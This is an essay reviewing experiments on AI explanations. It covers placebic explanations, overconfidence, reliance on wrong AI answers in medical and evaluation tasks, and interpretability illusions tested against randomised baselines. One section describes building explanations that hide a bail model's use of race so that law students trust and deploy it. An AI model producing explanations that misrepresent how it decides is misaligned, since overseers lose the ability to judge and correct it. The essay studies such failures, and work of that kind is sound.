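In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen worries that other people can exploit the feeling of understanding. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people use a sense of clarity as a signal that they can stop. Anyone who can produce that sense artificially can end an inquiry early. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which have a ready explanation for every event, and the scores and rankings that institutions use, which make complicated things easy to compare. A loan score of 42 "mainly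 because of income" has some of the same appeal, because the applicant gets a number and a cause, and thinking of a further question takes some effort.

De Regt replied to Trout that the unreliability of a feeling does not count against understanding, which De Regt regards as an ability. He and others also think the feeling can guide inquiry well in people whose feelings have been trained by feedback. A mechanic, for example, gradually learns when to trust the feeling that a diagnosis is right, because sometimes the car still won't start after the repair. Scientists can arrange similar corrections. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and analysis plans in advance, and formal models, which force them to spell out their assumptions.

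The reply seems right about mechanics, but it offers little reassurance about most users of AI explanations. An applicant, for example, sees one explanation, forms a belief about the model and never learns whether the belief was correct. Professional experience may not be enough either. Chromik and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts from explanation tools at face value and did not use them to find problems with the data or the model.

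### Explanations with nothing in them

If people respond to the feeling of having had something explained, an explanation with no content might work about as well as a real one. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues tested a version of this idea with 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier. A researcher asked to go first and gave either no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), or an empty one (that they had to make copies). *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason, and 94% when given the real one.

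The effect disappeared when the favour was larger, evidently because people then noticed the difference between the real reason and the empty one. When the researcher wanted to copy 20 pages, 24% agreed when given no reason, 24% when given the empty one, and 42% when given the real one. Valerie Folkes, who partly repeated the experiment in 1985, found that even for small favours people responded to the content of the reason, and agreed less often if the person asking could have avoided the problem. The photocopier study is therefore weak evidence that people accept any "because", and agreeing to a favour is also different from feeling that one understands.

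A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but contains no information. Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to AI in a study of 30 participants, all with a background in IT, who used a mock-up of a nutrition app. Participants had to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and the third saw real ones, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

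| Participants out of 10 who | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The middle row is the most interesting because it measures the feeling of understanding directly. The empty explanations did at least as well there as the real ones, but with ten people in a group, changing two answers would reverse that order. The design is also flawed because one of the placebic messages told participants that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The four who then chose the salad said they had wanted the best result, so they may have been responding to that promise, which the group without explanations never saw. Because the app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, even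 the real explanations described calculations that never took place.

Larger experiments since then have not clearly confirmed the effect. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, and showed them the predictions of a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also got explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. These explanations had content, but it was unrelated to how the predictions were made. Some praised the singer's delivery, although the AI supposedly knew only the artist, country and lyrics. No participant pointed this out, and most of those who commented found the explanations plausible.

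Yet people switched to the AI's answer in only about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them, whether or not they saw explanations. Stated trust was slightly higher with explanations, at a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 without. But only 31 people filled in that questionnaire, and none of the differences in trust or switching was statistically significant. Spillner and colleagues suspect that people rarely switched because they had become attached to the guesses they made before seeing the AI's.

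*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) measured satisfaction and performance in the same experiment. Online workers practised chess puzzles with an AI assistant that recommended a move whenever they made a mistake. Some got no explanation for the move, some got a placebic one ("This move is the most advantageous") and some got an "actionable" one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). Participants then solved new puzzles without help, and scored higher if they needed fewer moves and less time.

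On the new puzzles, people who had received actionable explanations averaged 0.129, those who had received placebic (empty) ones 0.102, and those who had received none 0.110. Only the difference between the actionable and placebic groups was significant. During practice, the placebic group had scored highest, at 0.130. The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, and the actionable group did not rate its explanations as more explanatory than the placebic group rated its own. A survey alone would have missed that actionable explanations taught people more than placebic ones.

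Shymanski and colleagues' data do not support their hypothesis that almost any explanation makes people more satisfied than none. The group without explanations was, if anything, the most satisfied. One possible reason is that the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed people. The experiment also tested whether people had learned chess tactics, which is different from understanding how the assistant chose its moves.

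All of these samples are small for the conclusions people might draw from them. An experiment needs about 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. Eiband and colleagues had 10, the Eurovision trust scores came from groups of 15 and 16, and the chess study had 20 to 25 people per group for the test and 29 to 35 for the survey. The nutrition study therefore doesn't establish that placebic explanations raise trust, though they may well do so in some settings. Likewise, the lack of a significant difference in the chess survey doesn't show that people like empty and useful explanations equally.

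### Overrating one's grasp of a model

Real explanations can also lead people to overestimate their understanding. Chromik and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each loan request. Participants saw a table of 16 requests with the predicted risks, and coloured cells showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the risk from the average of 32%. Having three or more dependents, for example, lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also call up new requests and try out invented borrowers.

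Forty people recruited through a university took part with a moderator present, and 107 online workers with at least an undergraduate degree took part alone. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of each feature, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the effects of particular values and how these interacted.

| Average rating after | With moderator (40) | Online (107) |
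|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with about 1.9 for guessing. Their wrong answers were also closer to the truth than guesses, so they had learned something, but much less than their ratings implied. By the end, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

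This is better evidence than the placebic studies, because the samples are larger, each person's ratings are compared with their own earlier ones, and the test measured what people could do. But everyone in the online group saw the bare predictions first, so the initial rise of 0.42 points could come partly from spending longer with the table. Every group that took the test had already seen explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped. The online group's drop of 0.14 points after writing is also about the size of the drop that Meyers and colleagues found in people who had merely copied out text.

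The six participants who thought aloud showed how the overestimate arises. They understood the explanations of individual borrowers but struggled to tell which ones were typical. Some remembered a striking case as a general rule, for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, had also contributed. Some assumed that increasing a feature, such as the number of dependents, would always move the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it did not.

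People can also underrate their own understanding. In *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 43 people without AI expertise studied explanations of an Austrian algorithm for scoring job-seekers. One participant's rating of their own understanding fell from 4 to 3 out of 5, though they answered all four questions correctly. Another participant, a job-seeker, went from 1 to 4 with two answers right, which is close to what guessing would give. A third called their understanding "good" both times but said it was much better informed the second time. As people learn more about a system, they may raise their standard for what counts as understanding it.

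These experiments give the most support to the lack of any test as a possible source of false understanding. The form of an explanation may also contribute, but the evidence comes mainly from ten people who used a nutrition app. Ease of reading, or fluency, is another plausible cause. Chromik and colleagues suggest that simple-looking explanations of complex models may produce an "easiness effect", but none of these researchers varied how easy an explanation was to read while keeping its content the same.

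Taking a test may not correct the feeling of understanding unless people learn how they did. The online workers got most of the prediction questions wrong, but their ratings barely changed until they saw the correct answers, when the ratings fell by a full point.

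## Do explanations help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones?

Explanations usually don't help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In most experiments that examine right and wrong answers separately, people who saw an explanation became more likely to accept both. The AI in these experiments is mostly right, so people who accept more of its answers also make more correct decisions on average. That can look like better judgment even when people have become worse at catching the AI's errors. The main exceptions come from tasks where people may have been able to check the reasoning themselves.

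For several years, researchers judged explanations by whether people made better decisions with an explained AI than they did alone, and people generally did. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that these studies mostly used an AI that was much more accurate than people, and that in every study the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. If people are right 60% of the time and the AI 90%, an explanation that persuades them to accept every answer will raise their accuracy to 90%, even if it contains no information about any particular case.

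Bansal and colleagues tested whether a person and an AI could do better together than either could alone. The pairs did better on every task, but explanations gave no apparent benefit over displaying the AI's confidence in its answer. A fair test of explanations therefore has to compare answers with and without explanations, and report results separately for the AI's correct and incorrect answers.

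### How average accuracy can rise while errors get harder to catch

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, ran an experiment of this kind with 257 medical students in Wuhan. Each student read 15 short cases and chose among five medicines, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The students divided 100 percentage points among the five options, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Half of the students saw only the recommendation, and the other half also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning. Students earned more money when they put more points on the correct medicine. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time, and the students had averaged 62% on similar questions without help.

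The table gives the average weight on the correct medicine after the advice, first without and then with explanations.

| Students | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.4% → 93.7% | 14.3% → 9.4% |
| Those whose first choice was correct | 96.2% → 96.8% | 35.7% → 21.3% |
| Those whose first choice was wrong | 74.6% → 88.4% | 4.9% → 3.6% |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right and subtracted 4.9 points when it was wrong. Almost all of the gain came from students who had first chosen the wrong medicine, and most of the loss came from students who had first chosen the right one and switched after reading the AI's reasons.

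To get the overall effect, weight each figure by how often it applies:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

So explanations helped on average. If the AI were right with probability *p* and the two effects stayed the same, explanations would leave average accuracy unchanged when *p* × 6.3 = (1 − *p*) × 4.9, which gives *p* = 4.9 / 11.2, or about 44%. They would raise average accuracy with any AI more accurate than that.

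The average improves even though students catch fewer of the AI's errors. If the weights are treated as the share of students who get each case right, then over 1,000 cases explanations would raise the number of correct answers from about 677 to 709. But the AI gets 270 of those cases wrong, and students would correct only about 25 of these errors with explanations, compared with 39 without them. If the AI were 95% accurate and explanations had the same effects on the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong, the average gain would grow from about 3.2 points to 5.7, but students would still catch a smaller share of its errors with explanations than without them.

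The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. At 73% accuracy, explanations would do more harm than good if a point lost on the AI's errors mattered more than about three and a half times as much as a point gained elsewhere. That could easily be true of a system whose rare mistakes are dangerous, especially if a person is involved specifically to stop them.

These numbers are uncertain. *AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues), another draft on the same 257 students and 3,855 decisions, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. With those figures, the net benefit would fall to 1.9 points and the break-even accuracy would rise to 52%. The direction of the effects is the same in both drafts and is probably more reliable than either break-even figure.

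It is also unclear whether explanations made the students worse at telling good advice from bad, or just more trusting of all advice. Khanna and colleagues inferred how accurate each student thought the AI was from how far the student's probabilities moved. For example, a student who goes from 30% to 85% on a medicine after the AI recommends it has reacted as if the AI were right about 77% of the time. Without explanations, students treated the AI as 83.9% accurate when it was right and 75.8% accurate when it was wrong. With explanations, the figures were 88.2% and 79.2%. Both figures rose, but the gap between them barely changed. Students also overrated the AI even without explanations.

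By a different measure, explanations may have made students worse at telling right advice from wrong. Explanations increased the total change in students' probabilities by 0.084 when the advice was wrong and by only 0.030 when it was right, on a scale from 0 to about 1.4. But students who already agreed with correct advice could not move much closer to it, so some of that difference may not reflect their judgment.

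Showing students the AI's uncertainty gave them some protection against its errors. Half saw a single recommendation, and half saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students put 18.2% on the correct medicine if they saw probabilities and 10.4% if they did not, perhaps partly because the second choice was sometimes right. Explanations reduced these figures to 11.6% and 7.3%. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations do more harm when shown with probabilities, but the drops of 6.6 and 3.1 points each have a standard error of more than 2 points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Students who saw both probabilities and explanations still did no worse on the AI's errors than those who saw a single recommendation without an explanation.

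### The same pattern among lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran a similar test with 623 members of the public who had no medical training. Participants decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from an AI that was right about 10 of them. Some saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that mattered, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging without help.

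| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation in words | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The four kinds of help come in the same order in every column, so the more an explanation helped overall, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so each point of accuracy lost when the AI was wrong adds a point to acceptance when wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, explanations in words raised acceptance when right by 4.8 points and acceptance when wrong by 6.5, so discrimination fell slightly. But overall accuracy rose by 2.9 points because the AI was right 83% of the time. With these effects, the break-even accuracy would be about 58%.

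The explanations applied vague criteria to ambiguous features more often than they described features that were not in the image, which was rare. In one case the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that one half did not match the other. That was a reasonable description of the mole, but a person without training could not have known that it was not enough to diagnose melanoma.

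A smaller randomised trial, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), was even less favourable to explanations. Among 111 novice medical students, misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over no explanation. If correct explanations really added nothing, no level of AI accuracy would make up for the harm from misleading ones. But a trial of this size could easily miss a benefit of a few points, which is what Khanna and colleagues measured.

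### More agreement without better decisions

People also follow explained advice more in practical work. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a global health competition and made 3,002 decisions. They worked without AI help, with only pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with recommendations and written reasons.

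Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. They did better than evaluators without AI help, whether or not the recommendations came with written reasons. Adding reasons increased compliance further but did not improve decisions. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed more when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria, and suggest that evaluators used coherence as a shortcut for judging whether the advice was good. They also saw signs that written reasons led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. Such mistakes are hard to notice because nobody finds out what a rejected project would have achieved.

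If persuasive reasons are the problem, more persuasive reasons should do more harm. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) with 320 online participants, 40 in each of eight groups. Participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned above a certain income. They saw a table of facts about the person, along with GPT-4o's prediction. The prediction came either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

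Marusich and colleagues had predicted that accuracy would fall as persuasiveness rose, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.44). Participants did follow the AI more when they saw explanations. The increase was clearest for the neutral explanations and seemed to tail off for the most persuasive ones, perhaps because exaggerated language put people off.

The AI was right about 70% of the time, so people who followed it more often, regardless of whether it was right, would normally have become more accurate, but they did not. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on incorrect predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling which ones to follow. Among these participants, 30% were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of those given neutral explanations and 23% to 24% of those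 given persuasive ones, but those differences were not significant.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Most explanations support the answer they accompany. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared such explanations with arguments for and against the answer. They recruited high-school graduates online to judge whether a language model had correctly answered hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow the explanations but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

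Five groups of about 25 people saw the model's answer. One group saw nothing else. Each of the other four also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it produced while working on the problem), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong | Discrimination |
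|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as paired arguments did. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, but it did so much more for right answers. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of correctness, and that only paired arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

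People who saw paired arguments did accept the fewest wrong answers, which is an advantage where accepting an error is worse than rejecting a correct answer. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 points in either direction. The 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted is well within that margin. The result justifies testing paired arguments in a larger experiment, and perhaps also debate, where two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge.

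Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which explanations helped. In 83% of cases, they said a one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72% for paired arguments and 57% for traces. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments after seeing the answer, so they could not record how the first model reached it. The traces came from the first model's work on the problem, though even they may not describe that work faithfully. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%).

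### Where explanations have helped

Cohen, Feng and Bloch found opposite results on two kinds of reasoning task. They use the term "Persuasion Paradox" for fluent explanations making people more confident and more reliant on the AI without reliably making them more accurate. This happened on visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. Explanations raised confidence but did not improve accuracy over the AI's prediction alone, and they made people much less likely to recover when the AI was wrong. Showing the AI's probabilities worked better, as did using the AI's answer when its confidence was high and leaving the other cases to people.

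On logic questions from the US law school admission test, however, explanations from a language model produced the highest accuracy and the highest rate of recovery from AI errors, ahead of both probabilities and explanations written by human experts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fluent explanations generally mislead people. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the effect depends strongly on the task.

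The most favourable medical result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 20 cases each to 101 US radiologists averaging nearly 14 years of medical experience. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (*p* = 0.040).

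Part of that second difference may have come from more accurate diagnoses. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, so radiologists who simply copied it would have gained 5 percentage points. The advantage over the plain diagnosis was also no longer significant at the 5% level once Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for differences in the radiologists' backgrounds. The study is encouraging, but an experiment that attached different explanations to identical diagnoses would be more convincing.

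Doctors also seemed to resist bad explanations in the skin disease experiments, where Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a patient's condition from a photograph. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, and that resistance grew with clinical experience. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article on the same research, Zewe quotes Xu's interpretation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training.

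That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they rarely had a correct diagnosis for the AI to change, and their accuracy could not fall far. Even if they resisted bad explanations, that doesn't show they benefited from good ones. They did best with the AI's prediction alone, and explanations in words helped them least.

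Expertise did not protect people in every study. The medical students in Wuhan who had chosen the right medicine lost the most when the AI was wrong. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues on the MIT Solve experiment, reported that written reasons had similar effects on experts and non-experts.

### Do explanations help when people can check them?

Whether people can check an explanation could account for much of this. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, whose work Palod and colleagues build on, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people decide only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. In a logic question, all the premises are on the page, so a reader can check each step of the argument against them. A person without medical training can't do the same with a claim about what an irregular mole means. If Fok and Weld are right,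 explanations should help people tell right answers from wrong ones when they can check the explanations, and mostly make them more likely to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong, when they can't.

Cohen and colleagues' results fit this well. Readers could check a written argument about a logic question, but a description of a visual pattern may be harder to follow than the pattern itself. Palod and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and others (2025) on general-knowledge questions, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on the wrong answers when the explanations included sources or inconsistencies. They can look up a source, and they can notice an inconsistency without knowing the answer.

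The MIT Solve experiment offers partial support. Lane and colleagues divided the screening criteria into objective ones, which evaluators could check against the facts, and subjective ones, which called for opinion. Evaluators were 12 points more likely to follow the AI on subjective criteria when its recommendations came with written reasons, but the reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria. When the AI recommended rejecting an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more while considering the recommendation were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had seen reasons. The reasons seem to have been less persuasive when evaluators could check the criteria, but this doesn't show that the reasons improved anyone's decisions.

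The exam questions allow a rougher test, because participants said beforehand whether they could solve each one. The table gives the share of the AI's answers that they correctly identified as right or wrong.

| Participant's view of the question | Answer only | Reasoning trace | Summary of the trace | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
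| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who already knew the answer did no better with an explanation. One-sided and paired arguments both helped most when people might have solved the problem themselves, which is where checking should be both possible and worthwhile. Summaries, by contrast, helped most when people could not solve the problem. Some of these groups must be very small, since few people claimed to know the answer to a hard exam question, so the table is suggestive at best.

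Other evidence suggests that being able to check an explanation is not enough. Michigan Engineering reports an experiment in which biased AI models seriously lowered clinicians' diagnostic performance. The explanations showed that the models were relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians knew enough to see that this was irrelevant, but the explanations did not help their performance recover. They may not have looked closely, or they may have noticed the problem without knowing the right diagnosis.

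An explanation can also pass a check even though the answer is wrong. In *Fool Me Once* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with help from an AI, which gave text explanations, visual ones, both or none. Text explanations led them to rely on the AI too much. Explanations improved performance when right answers came with accurate explanations and wrong answers with inaccurate ones. When a wrong answer came with an accurate explanation, the explanation misled people into agreeing with the AI. For example, a text might accurately describe a shadow on a lung but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a doctor who compared the description with the image would find no error.

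Being able to check an explanation probably helps people only when a wrong answer must come with an error in the part they check. A false mathematical conclusion requires a faulty step somewhere in its proof. But a wrong diagnosis can come with an accurate list of symptoms, because the same symptoms can point to several diseases. That would explain why explanations helped people on logic questions and often failed in medicine, even among people with medical training.

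None of these experiments varied checkability on its own. Logic questions differ from visual puzzles, and objective criteria from subjective ones, in more than how easy they are to check. A direct test would give everyone the same logic questions, AI answers and arguments, but let only half the participants look back at the premises while they decide. If checkability is what matters, that half should reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones. Even then, they would have learned whether each answer follows from the premises, but not necessarily anything about how the AI produced it.

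## Can a convincing explanation be wrong about the model?

An explanation can match a model's predictions in nearly every case, satisfy people who know the subject, and still be wrong about how the model decides. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, showed this with law students and a model that predicted whether defendants out on bail would flee or commit another crime.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 students who knew something about bail decisions which facts a model for those decisions should use. Most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. Next, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

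| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation using race, gender, jail time and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation using none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation using jail time and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten people in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% is one or two students. But the difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is much too large to be chance. The comments point to the same cause, since the students mostly decided by whether race and gender appeared, even though the instructions warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

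An explanation that omits race can agree with a model that uses it because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that if two facts always go together, an explanation that uses one will match a model that uses the other every time. The loan officer who believed the model refused low earners, when it really used postcode, was nearly in this situation. If everyone in the penalised postcodes had earned less than everyone elsewhere, that belief would have fitted every past decision. So even perfect agreement with past decisions can't establish that an explanation is faithful.

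The students might have done better if they could have asked questions. Six others used a tool that let them explore different explanations of the bail model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense because the tool answered a question about race with rules that mentioned race.

### Running the analysis on a model that has learned nothing

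Researchers who develop explanation methods can run a check that the law students could not. In this check, known as a randomised baseline, they replace a model's trained weights with random numbers and repeat the analysis. The randomised model has learned nothing, so if the analysis gives much the same result, the original result was not evidence of what the trained model had learned.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers to test saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) relates that the maps could still look plausible after the weights had been randomised. People can easily miss this failure because a heat map that follows the outline of a dog looks right to anyone who can see the dog, even if the network can't tell a dog from a bus.

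Changing the data, like scrambling the weights, can reveal that a convincing explanation is wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied single neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Using a common method, they ran many sentences through the model, collected those that activated a neuron most strongly, and looked for what those sentences had in common. The neurons seemed to have clear meanings, but the meanings changed from one dataset to another. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, according to a survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023). A neuron might, for instance, seem to detect praise in film reviews and dates in encyclopedia articles. A researcher who had looked only at reviews would have had a convincing label and no reason to doubt it.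 Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore advise testing every such label on several datasets.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomised baseline to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks that split a model's internal activity into "features" that people can hopefully name. Because there are tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model describe them. They then score each description by how well it lets a language model guess which words in other passages activate the feature.

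Heap and colleagues compared trained language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to copies with randomised weights. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

A further control suggests why. When Heap and colleagues gave a word new random numbers each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. An ordinary random network represents each word by the same numbers every time, and that information can persist through many layers of random arithmetic. A feature in an untrained model might therefore respond reliably to the word "Tuesday", and a description that said so would be correct but would reveal nothing that the model had learned. Features in the later layers of trained models did respond to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those in the random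 models stayed tied to one or a few words. The usual score doesn't capture this difference because it measures only how predictable a feature is.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an autoencoder can reproduce data well without recovering most of the features that make it up. The first test used artificial data built from 3,200 known features, instead of a language model, so that the researchers could count how many features each autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic of two set-ups, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%.

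Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders on a real language model with ones in which some components stayed at or near random values. The trained versions scored 0.90 for their descriptions and 0.72 on a test of using features to edit the model's behaviour, while the partly random ones scored 0.87 and 0.73. These results are less damning than they sound, because the baseline that came closest to full training could turn each random direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room to learn. But the scores clearly aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

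### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found small regions of its brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the photographs. It had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher runs 1,000 tests on pure noise and accepts any result with a 5% or lower probability of arising by chance, about 50 tests will produce a false positive.

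The paper reports the same result for a BERT model with random weights. When the model processes 300 sentences from film reviews and the activity in each layer is split into components, some components correlate with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property out of a network's internal activity, also predicts the sentiment better than chance. Anyone who saw only these results might conclude that the model had learned to recognise sentiment.

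A standard correction for the number of tests removes the correlations, but the probe needs a different remedy. The paper proposes repeating the analysis on *B* random networks and counting how many, *k*, score at least as well as the trained one. The probability of seeing such a result when nothing has been learned is then estimated as

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 random networks does as well, *p* is about 0.048, and if none of 100 does, it is about 0.01.

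The paper runs this test with 100 random networks on three tasks:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. The later layers did show an upward trend.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. Much of the information about whether a word is a noun or a verb is already in the word itself.
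- **Geography.** Probes tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's response to their names. The numbers that the model assigns to words before any layer processes them already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, but the trained layers improved it slightly, and by the final layers the difference from the baseline was clear.

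The geography result shows that a randomised baseline can confirm a finding as well as refute one. This baseline also changes what the finding is, because it kept the trained word representations and scrambled only the layers above them. The comparison therefore measures what those layers add to the geographic information already in the word representations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

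- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the sample, the random starting point or the analyst's settings, or the analyst runs many tests without correcting for it.
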